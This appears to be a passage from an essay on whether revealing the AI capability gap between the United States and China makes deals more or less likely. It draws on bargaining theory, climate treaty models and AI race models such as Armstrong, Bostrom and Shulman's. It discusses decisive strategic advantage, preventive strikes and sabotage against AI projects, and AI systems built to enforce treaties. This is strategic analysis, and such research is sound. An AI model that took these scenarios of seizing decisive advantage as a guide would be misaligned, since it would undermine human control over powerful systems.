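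These figures depend on how much governments fear losing. If 10,000 units were just twice as good as 5,000, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000 and neither side would gain by insuring itself. With the square-root values from the farming example, the joint gain at even odds is 4,900, and the leader rejects an even split once its chance of winning passes 70 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary written for an online reading group, he thought that compromise might be easier than people expect because extra resources matter less to those who already have plenty, but that this could become less true, for instance if resources could buy extra years of life.

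The model also leaves out the cost of racing. As in Fearon's dispute over 100 dollars, avoiding that cost gives the two sides something to share even when they know who would win. If the race destroyed a fifth of the prize, a leader certain to win would expect 8,000 units, and the two sides could still share the 2,000 that a deal would save. Disclosure removes the insurance motive for a deal but not the motive to avoid the cost of racing.

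Forethought also proves that waiting reduces the joint gain on average, even if one side is already ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and evidence over the next year is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 per cent. The average stays at 80 because two rational governments would already have allowed for any change they expected. The joint gain is 8,410 today. Next year it will be 9,350 if the leader's chance falls to 70 per cent and 6,020 if it rises to 90, an average of about 7,700.

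The leader may still want to wait, since most of the fall in the joint gain comes from an improvement in its own alternative. If the two sides always divide the joint gain equally, the leader gets 5,790 units by signing today but values next year's prospects at 6,090. The laggard gets 4,210 today and values next year's prospects at 3,760. Both would be better off if the laggard offered the leader 6,100 to sign now and kept 3,900. Forethought concludes that such an offer should make an early deal possible at any odds. Signing early saves the two sides only about 150 units between them if they are sure to sign next year anyway, and the greater danger in waiting is that one of them will become certain of victory before they sign.

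### Equal ignorance and conflicting confidence

The governments in this model agree about the odds, but they could make a deal even if they disagreed widely. If each gave itself a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would want 3,980 units, and there would be enough for both. If each gave itself 95 per cent, each would want 6,310, and no deal would be possible.

In that case, a test would help whatever the result. If it showed even odds, the joint gain would be 9,800 units, and if it showed that one side had a 99 per cent chance of winning, the gain would be 880. But if the two governments had already believed the odds were even, the second result would reduce their joint gain from 9,800 units to 880. Whether the test helps or hinders therefore depends on what the governments believed beforehand.

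Equal ignorance is also fragile, because either side would gain by secretly ending it. Suppose A's spies find out whether its chance of winning is 99 per cent or 1 per cent, and B knows that they have found out but not which it is. If B proposes an even split, A will accept only if its chance is 1 per cent. B would then receive 5,000 units when it could have had a 99 per cent chance of winning, which it values at 9,120. If A's chance is 99 per cent, A would refuse, and B would almost certainly lose everything.

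B does better to offer A just over 9,120 units whatever the news was, because B prefers the remaining 880 to its own gamble. By keeping its secret, A therefore gets much more than the 5,000 it would have received if both had been ignorant, and all of the gain comes out of B's share. Hirshleifer found the same contrast in his corn market, where one person could make a large profit from knowing something that would have benefited nobody if everyone had known it.

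Once B suspects that A has such a secret, it has good reason to want a public test. The prospect of a fair division after a public result was worth about 2,050 units to each side, more than twice what B can keep when only A knows. So a government that would prefer that nobody knew the ranking may come to favour disclosure because it suspects that its rival already knows.

### What climate treaty models find

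Economists have studied the veil of uncertainty most closely in models of climate treaties, where governments can sign before or after they learn what climate change will cost them. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more similar before they learn how a problem will affect them. They conclude that negotiations should start early and that better scientific information may do more harm than good.

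*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, extends Na and Shin's three-country model to any number of countries. In a three-country example, each unit by which any country cuts its emissions brings the three countries benefits of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each country pays half the square of its own cut, so large cuts are disproportionately expensive. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while a country outside the treaty considers only itself.

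| Country's benefit per unit cut | Payoff in a treaty of all three | Payoff if it leaves and the others stay | Payoff with no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

If the countries know their benefits before they decide whether to join, the one with the smallest benefit will leave, because the treaty would require it to make expensive cuts for the others' sake. The other two cannot sustain a treaty either, and the total payoff falls from 54 to 29. If they must decide before they know, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. Each then expects a payoff of 18 whether it stays or leaves, so all three join only under the model's assumption that an indifferent country stays.

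The treaty can survive full knowledge if countries can compensate one another. The three payoffs from leaving add up to 51, whereas the treaty produces 54, so there is enough to pay every country to stay. Finus and Pintassilgo find that, with ten or more countries, learning first and then making such payments gives a higher total than never learning. Countries gain more by cooperating when they differ more.

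In a treaty to limit AI, the leader would resemble the country that benefits least, because it would give up the chance to extend its lead. If the laggard can offer something valuable in return, the two may agree even when both know who is ahead. In that case, disclosure would change the terms of the deal but not prevent it.

Information about the size of a shared problem has different effects. Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning always helps when countries know they will all benefit equally but not by how much, because it lets them match their cuts to the size of the problem. Kolstad and Ulph are more pessimistic about the same kind of uncertainty. In their model, a country either pollutes or stops completely, and treaty members stop only if enough countries have joined to make stopping worthwhile for the group.

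In a simple model, 20 countries each gain 1 by polluting, and each polluter does either 0.1 or 0.25 of damage to every country, with equal probability. If the countries learn the figure before signing a treaty to stop, ten join when the damage is low and four when it is high, because four are then enough to make stopping worthwhile. If they never learn it, six join. Learning first raises average membership from six to seven, but it also raises the average combined loss from 35 to 37, because the treaty is smallest when the damage is greatest. If the countries sign first and learn the figure before they act, only four join, and the average loss rises to 42.

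These results depend on the details. If the countries dislike risk strongly enough, learning first usually becomes better than never learning, because they form smaller treaties when they do not know the damage. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extends Na and Shin's model to many countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the veil is most likely to help when countries are less certain about who will gain than about how much there is to gain. On that view, an AI ranking is more likely to disrupt a treaty than evidence of a danger to everyone. The analogy is loose, because a climate treaty can survive many countries staying out, whereas an AI treaty between two great powers fails if either leaves.

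### Would the winner keep its promise?

The farmers can go to court if one of them refuses to share, but the United States and China cannot. Suppose they sign an even split and then learn that one of them has a 99 per cent chance of taking everything. If that country broke the deal, it would give up 5,000 units for a gamble it values at 9,120. News that would have prevented the deal could therefore also break it after signing. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that history is full of powerful parties breaking their deals.

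Forethought accepts that sanctions or damage to its reputation would not deter a state that expected to become unbeatable. One of its proposals is for the two powers to grow in step so that neither does, with each retaliating as soon as the other began to pull ahead. This would work only if each side could see the other's capabilities well enough and cared enough about future cooperation, and if no single breach could settle the contest. Both might also agree to remain vulnerable, so that a country would need a much larger lead before it could safely break the deal. But Forethought admits that a country might build the decisive technology in secret.

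Two governments that signed a deal without knowing who would win would therefore have to keep measuring each other's strength. While they remained roughly level, the measurements would reassure both. If one gained a large lead, the laggard would learn from the same measurements that it was in danger, and the leader would learn that it could probably win. The outcome would then depend on whether the laggard still had time to respond.

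Forethought also suggests that AI could make promises binding in new ways. Each country could give AI systems the power to punish the other side for a breach, or to damage its own resources if it broke the deal. The two countries could even build a joint military force controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the terms. In the past, a force strong enough to do this would have been the most valuable thing anyone could capture. Forethought hopes that systems designed by both sides would be easier to verify and harder to corrupt. But each government would still have to check that its rival's system worked as promised, and leaders might find such arrangements too strange to trust.

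A less ambitious deal could expire after some years or cover only certain resources, but the two sides might then race to be in the stronger position when it came up for renewal. They could also merge some functions, as members of the European Union have done, until neither could easily manage alone.

An agreement may be worth signing even if it could fail. If an even split has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, and failure returns both sides to the original gamble, each values the agreement at about 700 units, compared with 100 for no agreement. But if relying on the deal would leave a government with less than about a 7.5 per cent chance of winning after a breach, that government would do better not to sign. This is a realistic worry, because a rival would be most tempted to break the deal once it was far ahead. Forethought is unsure whether an agreement with such high stakes is possible,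 but is more hopeful than not.

When Forethought and finm (2026) posted the summary on a forum, some commenters proposed other agreements that might avoid the problem. OscarD suggested that the two powers build a single superintelligence together, which would remove the need to police a division of resources. They might agree to let it work out what is right because each expects moral reflection to vindicate its own political system. Like the racehorse owners, they could cooperate because they disagree about the result. Michael Dickens replied that governments willing to cooperate this closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt wondered whether the two powers could settle only the general principles of an exchange and trust wiser people later to work out fair terms.

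Another weakness of early deals is that the parties may not understand what they are giving up. Cotton-Barratt's idea would help with this too. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply almost at once, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that signed away part of the future before it knew what advanced AI could do might make a similar mistake.

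### The difficulty of starting early

*Superintelligence 28* explains that in 2014 Bostrom thought AI projects should begin to collaborate while nobody knew who would benefit most, partly to avoid a race in which every side neglects safety. But at such an early stage, few people consider the projects important enough to negotiate about. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

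Such a principle is easy to endorse because it commits nobody to a particular share. One member of the reading group predicted that everyone would support it until somebody gained an advantage and became unwilling to share. The same member thought a collaboration would last only if the parties were so closely intertwined that none could break away.

Governments now take AI seriously enough to negotiate, but they also have some idea who is ahead. Finke estimates that the United States has a seven-month lead, though nobody yet knows how to convert a lead in months into a chance of winning. If it gives the United States a 55 per cent chance of eventual dominance, Forethought's model still shows a joint gain of almost 9,800 units, and an even split remains attractive to both sides. If it gives the United States a 95 per cent chance, the gain falls to 3,690 units and an even split is no longer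 attractive to both sides.

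## When disclosure reveals a coming shift of power

Two governments with no secrets from each other may still fail to reach a deal because of a commitment problem, Fearon's second explanation for war. Powell worked out how large and fast a shift of power must be for this to happen. His answer explains how an accurate forecast shared by both sides can lead to a war that neither would have fought without it.

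### A forecast that prevents a deal

Suppose a rising state and a declining state will divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner gets both prizes. War would cost each side a little, enough that both would prefer an equally good settlement, but too little to affect the sums. The declining state would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from fighting.

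The declining state's expected gain from peace depends on next year's balance of power, because the rising state will then insist on a share that matches its new chance of winning. If that chance is 0.5, the declining state will get 0.5 next year and needs 0.7 this year to reach its 1.2. The rising state can concede that much. If the chance is 0.9, the declining state will get only 0.1 next year and needs 1.1 this year, which is more than the whole prize. The rising state would willingly promise it a bigger share of next year's prize, but nothing would force the rising state to keep that promise once it was strong.

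| Rising state's chance next year | Declining state's share next year | What it needs this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | deal |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | war |
| 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely, and neither side knows which | 0.3 on average | 0.9 | deal |

If neither state knows which balance is coming, the declining state needs 0.9 and the states stay at peace. If someone publishes the forecast before the states bargain, they fight whenever the forecast is 0.9. Disclosure therefore raises the chance of war from zero to one half, even though the forecast is correct and nobody was hiding anything.

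In general, if the rising state's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and *p*<sub>2</sub> next year, the declining state needs 1 − 2*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> this year. That is more than 1 when *p*<sub>2</sub> is more than twice *p*<sub>1</sub>. A rising state's chance of winning can therefore go from 0.4 to 0.8 without provoking a war.

A more destructive war would leave more room for a deal. In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one state can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the two-year example, the deal would survive even at 0.9 if war destroyed about 5 per cent of the prize. But rivals rarely look only one year ahead. If they divide a prize every year indefinitely, and care about distant years almost as much as this one, a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 leads to war unless fighting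 would destroy at least a third of everything at stake.

Powell shows that the same condition explains two other failures. When striking first brings a large advantage, continuing to negotiate shifts power by giving the rival a chance to strike first. A concession can also shift power if it includes something of military value. Fearon had found that a state will give up territory in small steps without fighting, but may fight if the next step would suddenly make its rival much stronger, for example by including a mountain pass. An AI agreement could contain such a step if it required the laggard to dismantle the data centres it would need to catch up.

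### Whether the news helps depends on what the states already fear

The forecast does harm in the example because the two states would have kept the peace without it. If both had instead thought there was an 80 per cent chance of the 0.9 balance, the declining state would have needed 1.02 and would have gone to war without any forecast. Publishing one would then prevent war in the one case out of five where the fear was unfounded. A perfect forecast can only make war more likely if the states put the chance below 75 per cent, and can only make it less likely if they put it above.

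It also matters whether the ignorance is shared. Suppose the rising state knows which balance is coming and the declining state does not. A rising state that will only reach 0.5 can expect 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from fighting now, so it will concede at most 0.7 for peace, keeping 0.3 this year and 0.5 next year. A rising state that will reach 0.9 could concede more, but a higher offer would reveal its prospects, and then no offer would be large enough. So it offers 0.7 as well. The declining state can't tell which rival it faces and needs 0.9 to accept the risk, so it fights every time. In this example, the states never fight if both are ignorant, fight half the time if both know, and always fight if only the rising state knows.

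A government with inside knowledge of its own AI programme is in the rising state's position. Once its rival suspects it has such knowledge, disclosure may be safer, even when the news is bad.

### The gap today and the gap tomorrow

A test of present capability does not directly measure *p*<sub>2</sub>, but it can still cause a war by changing the states' estimate of *p*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose both states expect the rising state to have a 0.7 chance of winning next year. If a test shows that its chance today is 0.5, the declining state needs a 0.7 share of what is in dispute this year, and they make a deal. If the test shows 0.3, the declining state needs 1.1, which is more than the whole, and attacks. News that a rival is weaker than expected can therefore be dangerous if both states still expect it to grow strong, because a larger shift in power lies ahead and fighting now looks more attractive.

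In AI, the rising state could be either the leader or the laggard. The leader may not yet have turned its lead into military power, so its rival can fight on nearly equal terms now but expects to lose that ability later. Or the laggard may be about to close the gap, which gives the leader a reason to act first. States cannot tell which case applies just from knowing that the capability gap is seven months. A rival would learn more from evidence of how the gap will change, such as signs that AI is speeding up AI research, so such evidence is more likely to alarm or calm it.

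### What states do as a rival's programme advances

The nearest precedents are nuclear weapons programmes. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can invest in such a programme and a rival that sees its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches and attacks once the weapon seems imminent. The programme may succeed before the rival notices, or the rival may attack by mistake because it overestimates the programme's progress. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits the model, contrary to earlier studies.

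In this model, the rival decides when to attack by estimating how long the programme will take to complete. It would postpone an attack if shown proof that the programme was years from success, and might attack if shown proof that it was months away. Better information would prevent some mistaken wars and some surprises, but would also help the rival time an attack it had good reason to make. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, accordingly lists improved intelligence among the measures that may have unintended effects.

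Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal either early in a programme, when it is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. But a state that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now. This complicates Forethought's case for early deals on AI, because a power that expects its bargaining position to improve has a reason to wait, and a forecast confirming that expectation would give it more reason to do so.

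Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) are more optimistic about transparency. They point out that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments, which a state chooses, rather than from economic growth. Suppose the rising state will stay at 0.4 unless it starts a programme that would take it to 0.9. If its rival can see the programme begin, the rival will attack before the programme is complete. The rising state knows this, so it does not start the programme, and peace holds.

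If its rival cannot see the programme, the rising state is tempted to pursue it, because it would get 0.4 this year and 0.9 next year, a total of 1.3, compared with 0.8 if it stayed as it was. The rival can foresee this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect that hidden investment can cause war and that perfect transparency about investment would prevent it.

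*Peaceful Uncertainty*, by contrast, seems to suggest that uncertainty about future power can prevent some wars. Most models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how power will shift. In this paper's model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. The commitment problem still causes wars, but fewer than the older models predict. Similarly, the two states in the example keep the peace while they don't know next year's balance of power.

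Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of shift. Disclosing a programme that a state can still cancel gives that state a reason to cancel it, whereas disclosing a shift that nobody can prevent only gives the declining state a reason to act quickly. AI involves both. A government can halt construction of a data centre when a rival objects, but it cannot so easily undo the discovery of a much cheaper way to train models, and it may have little control over the companies making such discoveries. The case for disclosing plans while a government can still change them is therefore stronger than the case for announcing a breakthrough it has already made.

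Powell gives a historical example of learning that led towards war. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but refused to assume so. Britain and France went on making larger concessions in the hope of finding one that would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that no acceptable concession would. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better information about Hitler's aims would have persuaded Britain earlier that no offer was worth making.

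None of this applies directly to the United States and China. A nuclear programme has a recognisable end point, which AI development may lack. States that attack a would-be nuclear power also usually do so before it can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both already have them.

### The dispute over ambiguity in AI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, presents differing views on where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps places it in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. In that period, states do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, so they prepare for the worst. She would prefer fast development that rivals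 can observe to slow development in secret.

Kreps envisions moderate openness, in which governments and companies would disclose test results, the scale of training and the computing power they use, but could keep their designs and training data private. She also expects AGI to help in a crisis by forecasting how each side would interpret the other's moves. She accepts that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage.

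Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, thinks that uncertainty about who would win is useful, because states that can't be confident of winning have a reason to look for something safer than a race. He expects the uncertainty to last, because experts disagree about what today's systems can do, new methods keep upsetting predictions based on computing power, and neither side knows what the other has stolen. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon, for instance, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

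Drexler fears that if it became clear who would win the AI race, the losing side would see a threat to its existence and might respond with nuclear weapons. He mentions that it could detonate one high above the sea near the leader's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming anybody, and the attacker might gamble that the leader would respond only in kind. A state that wrongly believed it was losing could act the same way.

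Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state has less reason to risk war by attacking the leader if it thinks it can still win the race to superintelligence. In a war game they cite, by contrast, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also argue that if one state pulled ahead gradually, the others would see the result coming and could intervene long before that state had a decisive advantage.

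But Katzke and Futerman do not recommend keeping the laggard hopeful, because it would stay hopeful only in a very close race. Both sides would then put almost everything into speed, and the front runner would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety. Tight security would not solve the problem either. It would stop the laggard from keeping pace by stealing the leader's work, but that would give the laggard more reason to use force.

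Kreps and Drexler disagree partly because they start from different assumptions about what governments expect. Kreps imagines governments that already fear the worst, like the states above the 75 per cent tipping point, so a forecast could only calm them, whereas Drexler imagines governments that do not yet expect to lose and so have more to fear from a forecast. Much of the uncertainty Kreps wants to clear up is also of a different kind. It comes from private information about a rival's intentions and limits, while Drexler wants to preserve shared uncertainty about the outcome. He favours transparency when it lets rivals check what weapons can and cannot do without exposing how they work.

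Even so, governments could not easily follow both pieces of advice. A rival would use the same test results and computing records that Kreps would make visible to forecast who is going to win. If they were published every few months, they would show how each side's capabilities were changing as well as their current level.

Kreps's historical example, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, comes from a period when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But the Soviet Union was also acquiring a nuclear arsenal in those years, and a known shift of power can cause crises too. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, in which Eisenhower was worried by a trend he could see. He wrote that the endless cost of staying far enough ahead to deter an attack might drive the country to war, and that they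 would then have to consider whether they had a duty to start it at the best moment.

How long the uncertainty lasts also matters. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. If development is that fast, governments will spend less time in the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but they will also have less time to find a response to bad news other than force.

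### Would the laggard attack?

A lagging state that learned it was about to lose might try sabotage before war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that comes too close, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. This is Debs and Monteiro's mechanism applied to AI, and it depends just as heavily on what rivals can see, because they have to notice a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from ordinary progress. With poor information, they may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

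The threat also has to be effective. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably would not work. If they are right, disclosure would leave a losing state to choose between accepting its position and starting an open war with a nuclear power.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's leading systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Policymakers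 with clear evidence of this would no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so would lose one reason for not attacking.

A decisive strategic advantage may be out of reach even with AGI. In the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test a first strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so news of a growing capability gap would be less of a reason to fight.

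Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A state lagging in AI might attack because it wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. For a government worried about preventive war, evidence about what AI can and cannot do to nuclear forces could therefore be more useful than a ranking of the two countries' models.

### Reassurance before disclosure

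News of a coming shift in power is less dangerous if the declining state has some trust in the rising one. In the two-year example, a declining state that faces the 0.9 balance and receives the whole of this year's prize will keep the peace as long as it expects 0.2 next year instead of 0.1. A one in four chance that the rising state would honour an even split next year is enough to raise its expectation to 0.2.

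*Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar argument about how the United States could reassure its adversaries. An adversary has a strong motive for preventive war only if it believes that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Modest reassurance may be enough to keep an adversary from attacking if it doubts any of these points, but one that was certain of all three would be far harder to reassure. An adversary that expects to catch up eventually needs reassurance only until then.

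Proof that the United States was about to pull ahead would remove the adversary's doubt about the timing, and the adversary's decision would then depend more on what it thought of American intentions. A leading state that planned to publish such proof would therefore need to do more beforehand to show restraint.

A leading state will find it difficult to demonstrate restraint because its commitment has to hold after it has become far more powerful. A financial penalty that looks severe today might be trivial once advanced AI has made the state many times richer. Its leaders may also change, or their aims may change once domination is within reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that spending money to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war and would be willing to spend just as much. A penalty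 for breaking the promise could work, but only if an aggressive state would lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain from domination.

One proposal is to keep many American AI chips in another country's territory. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack would be more convincing, provided adversaries could verify that the United States had no others. More familiar measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more control over war and covert action, and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes each of these measures as weak alone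 but suggests that several together might be enough.

Some of these signals would themselves reveal information. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for secret weapons programmes or autonomous weapons, a rival might conclude that new AI weapons were on the way. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the benefits of changing the rules for secret programmes probably outweigh this risk, since the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. The evidence would be weaker still if a government made such changes early, before it had a breakthrough to hide. At that stage, its rival would also still have the doubts that make modest reassurance effective.

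## How knowing the gap changes a race without an agreement

A state that learns it is falling behind can race harder instead of attacking, and the leader can respond by doing the same. In most negotiations over AI, both governments would face such a race if talks failed, so the more dangerous they expect it to be, the more they can gain from a deal.

Several mathematical models show how this danger might change when rivals learn who is ahead. In most of them there is no treaty, and each side does what is best for itself given what it expects from the other. These models therefore describe what happens without a deal, but don't show whether governments would reach one.

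### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

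Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5 it is half as bad, and at 0 the team does not care who wins.

The range *µ* determines how far a team can make up for lower ability by skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is enough to overcome any gap if *µ* is 0.5. If *µ* is 2, the gap between two teams is larger than one point a quarter of the time.

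Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, described here for two teams. In the first, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this situation, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that gives up a little safety slightly raises its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when both teams choose a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

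In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*). A strong team expects to win, so it has more to lose from an accident than to gain from haste. Only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is even weaker.

In the third case, both capabilities are public, and the leader bases its safety level on the capability gap, Δ. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity, *e*, is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* = 0.6. The laggard could overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the laggard an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the laggard would have an incentive to reduce its own safety and overtake.

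Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives the risk of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or 0 if *µ* is at least 2*e* |
| Its own capability | 1 − 2*µ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if *µ* is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) |
| Both capabilities | 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) if *µ* is below *e*; otherwise 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) + (*µ* − *e*)³/(3*eµ*²) |

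The next table applies these formulas to four races.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first race, publishing the ranking raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. Two strong teams, each with a capability of 1.8, both choose a safety level of 0.9 if each knows only its own capability. Once they learn that they are level, neither can take precautions without falling behind, so both cut their safety to 0. Disclosure can also help. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.6 without knowing the gap, but can be completely safe once it learns that it leads by a full point. The harm outweighs the benefit in this race because secrecy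 produces a dangerous result only when both teams are weak, while publicity produces one whenever they are close.

In the last race, capability matters so little that no team is very careful when capabilities are secret. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 0.5, would take only a third of the possible precautions. The low enmity between teams helps reduce the risk more when the ranking is public, because a team that knows it is behind would rather let a fairly careful leader win than win recklessly itself, and the leader can rely on that. Making the ranking public therefore reduces the risk from 78 to 67 per cent.

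In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know no one's capability, not even their own, which resembles shared uncertainty. In the first race, a test that revealed both teams' capabilities would raise the risk by 42 percentage points if the teams had known nothing, but by only 9 if each had already known its own. Governments that have tested their own models are closer to the second case.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more of what they know when enmity and the range of capability are both low, and keep it private when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach an agreement if one is needed. Reducing enmity avoids this dilemma. With *µ* at 2 and the ranking public, halving enmity reduces the risk from 42 to 23 per cent, while hiding the ranking instead would reduce it only to 33 per cent.

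### When luck plays a part

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub> are the two states' scores, again capability minus safety, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>A</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>))).

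Here *m* is decisiveness, or how much a lead affects the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of any lead. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20. States have little reason to sacrifice safety when a small lead hardly affects the result, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

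Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of disclosing the gap depends on its size. If the gap proves wide, both sides compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little need to hurry. Both cut back on safety to get ahead if it proves narrow. They illustrate these effects with Cold War episodes, including the launch of Sputnik and the American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers.

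Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the plotted case, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. This threshold is not general, because at those values the formulas without luck already give about the same risk, 49 per cent, for public and private knowledge.

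Luck improves safety most when rivals know that they are nearly level. Without luck, the smallest sacrifice of safety could decide the race. A little luck makes that sacrifice much less effective, so both sides quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states that fear a stronger rival, and a little luck changes their behaviour less.

Because nobody can measure decisiveness directly, Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how sure people are of what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb extra effort would bring them. In those years, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what they had to do, and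 the race had become more decisive. On this account, disclosure is safer early in a technology's development than near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could make a race riskier, and mentioned that experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away. Many people now expect it much sooner. If governments also believe they know how to build it, they may be approaching the conditions in which news of a narrow gap does most harm. Such news should alarm them less if they think the next step depends on an unpredictable discovery.

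### Laggards that still have a chance

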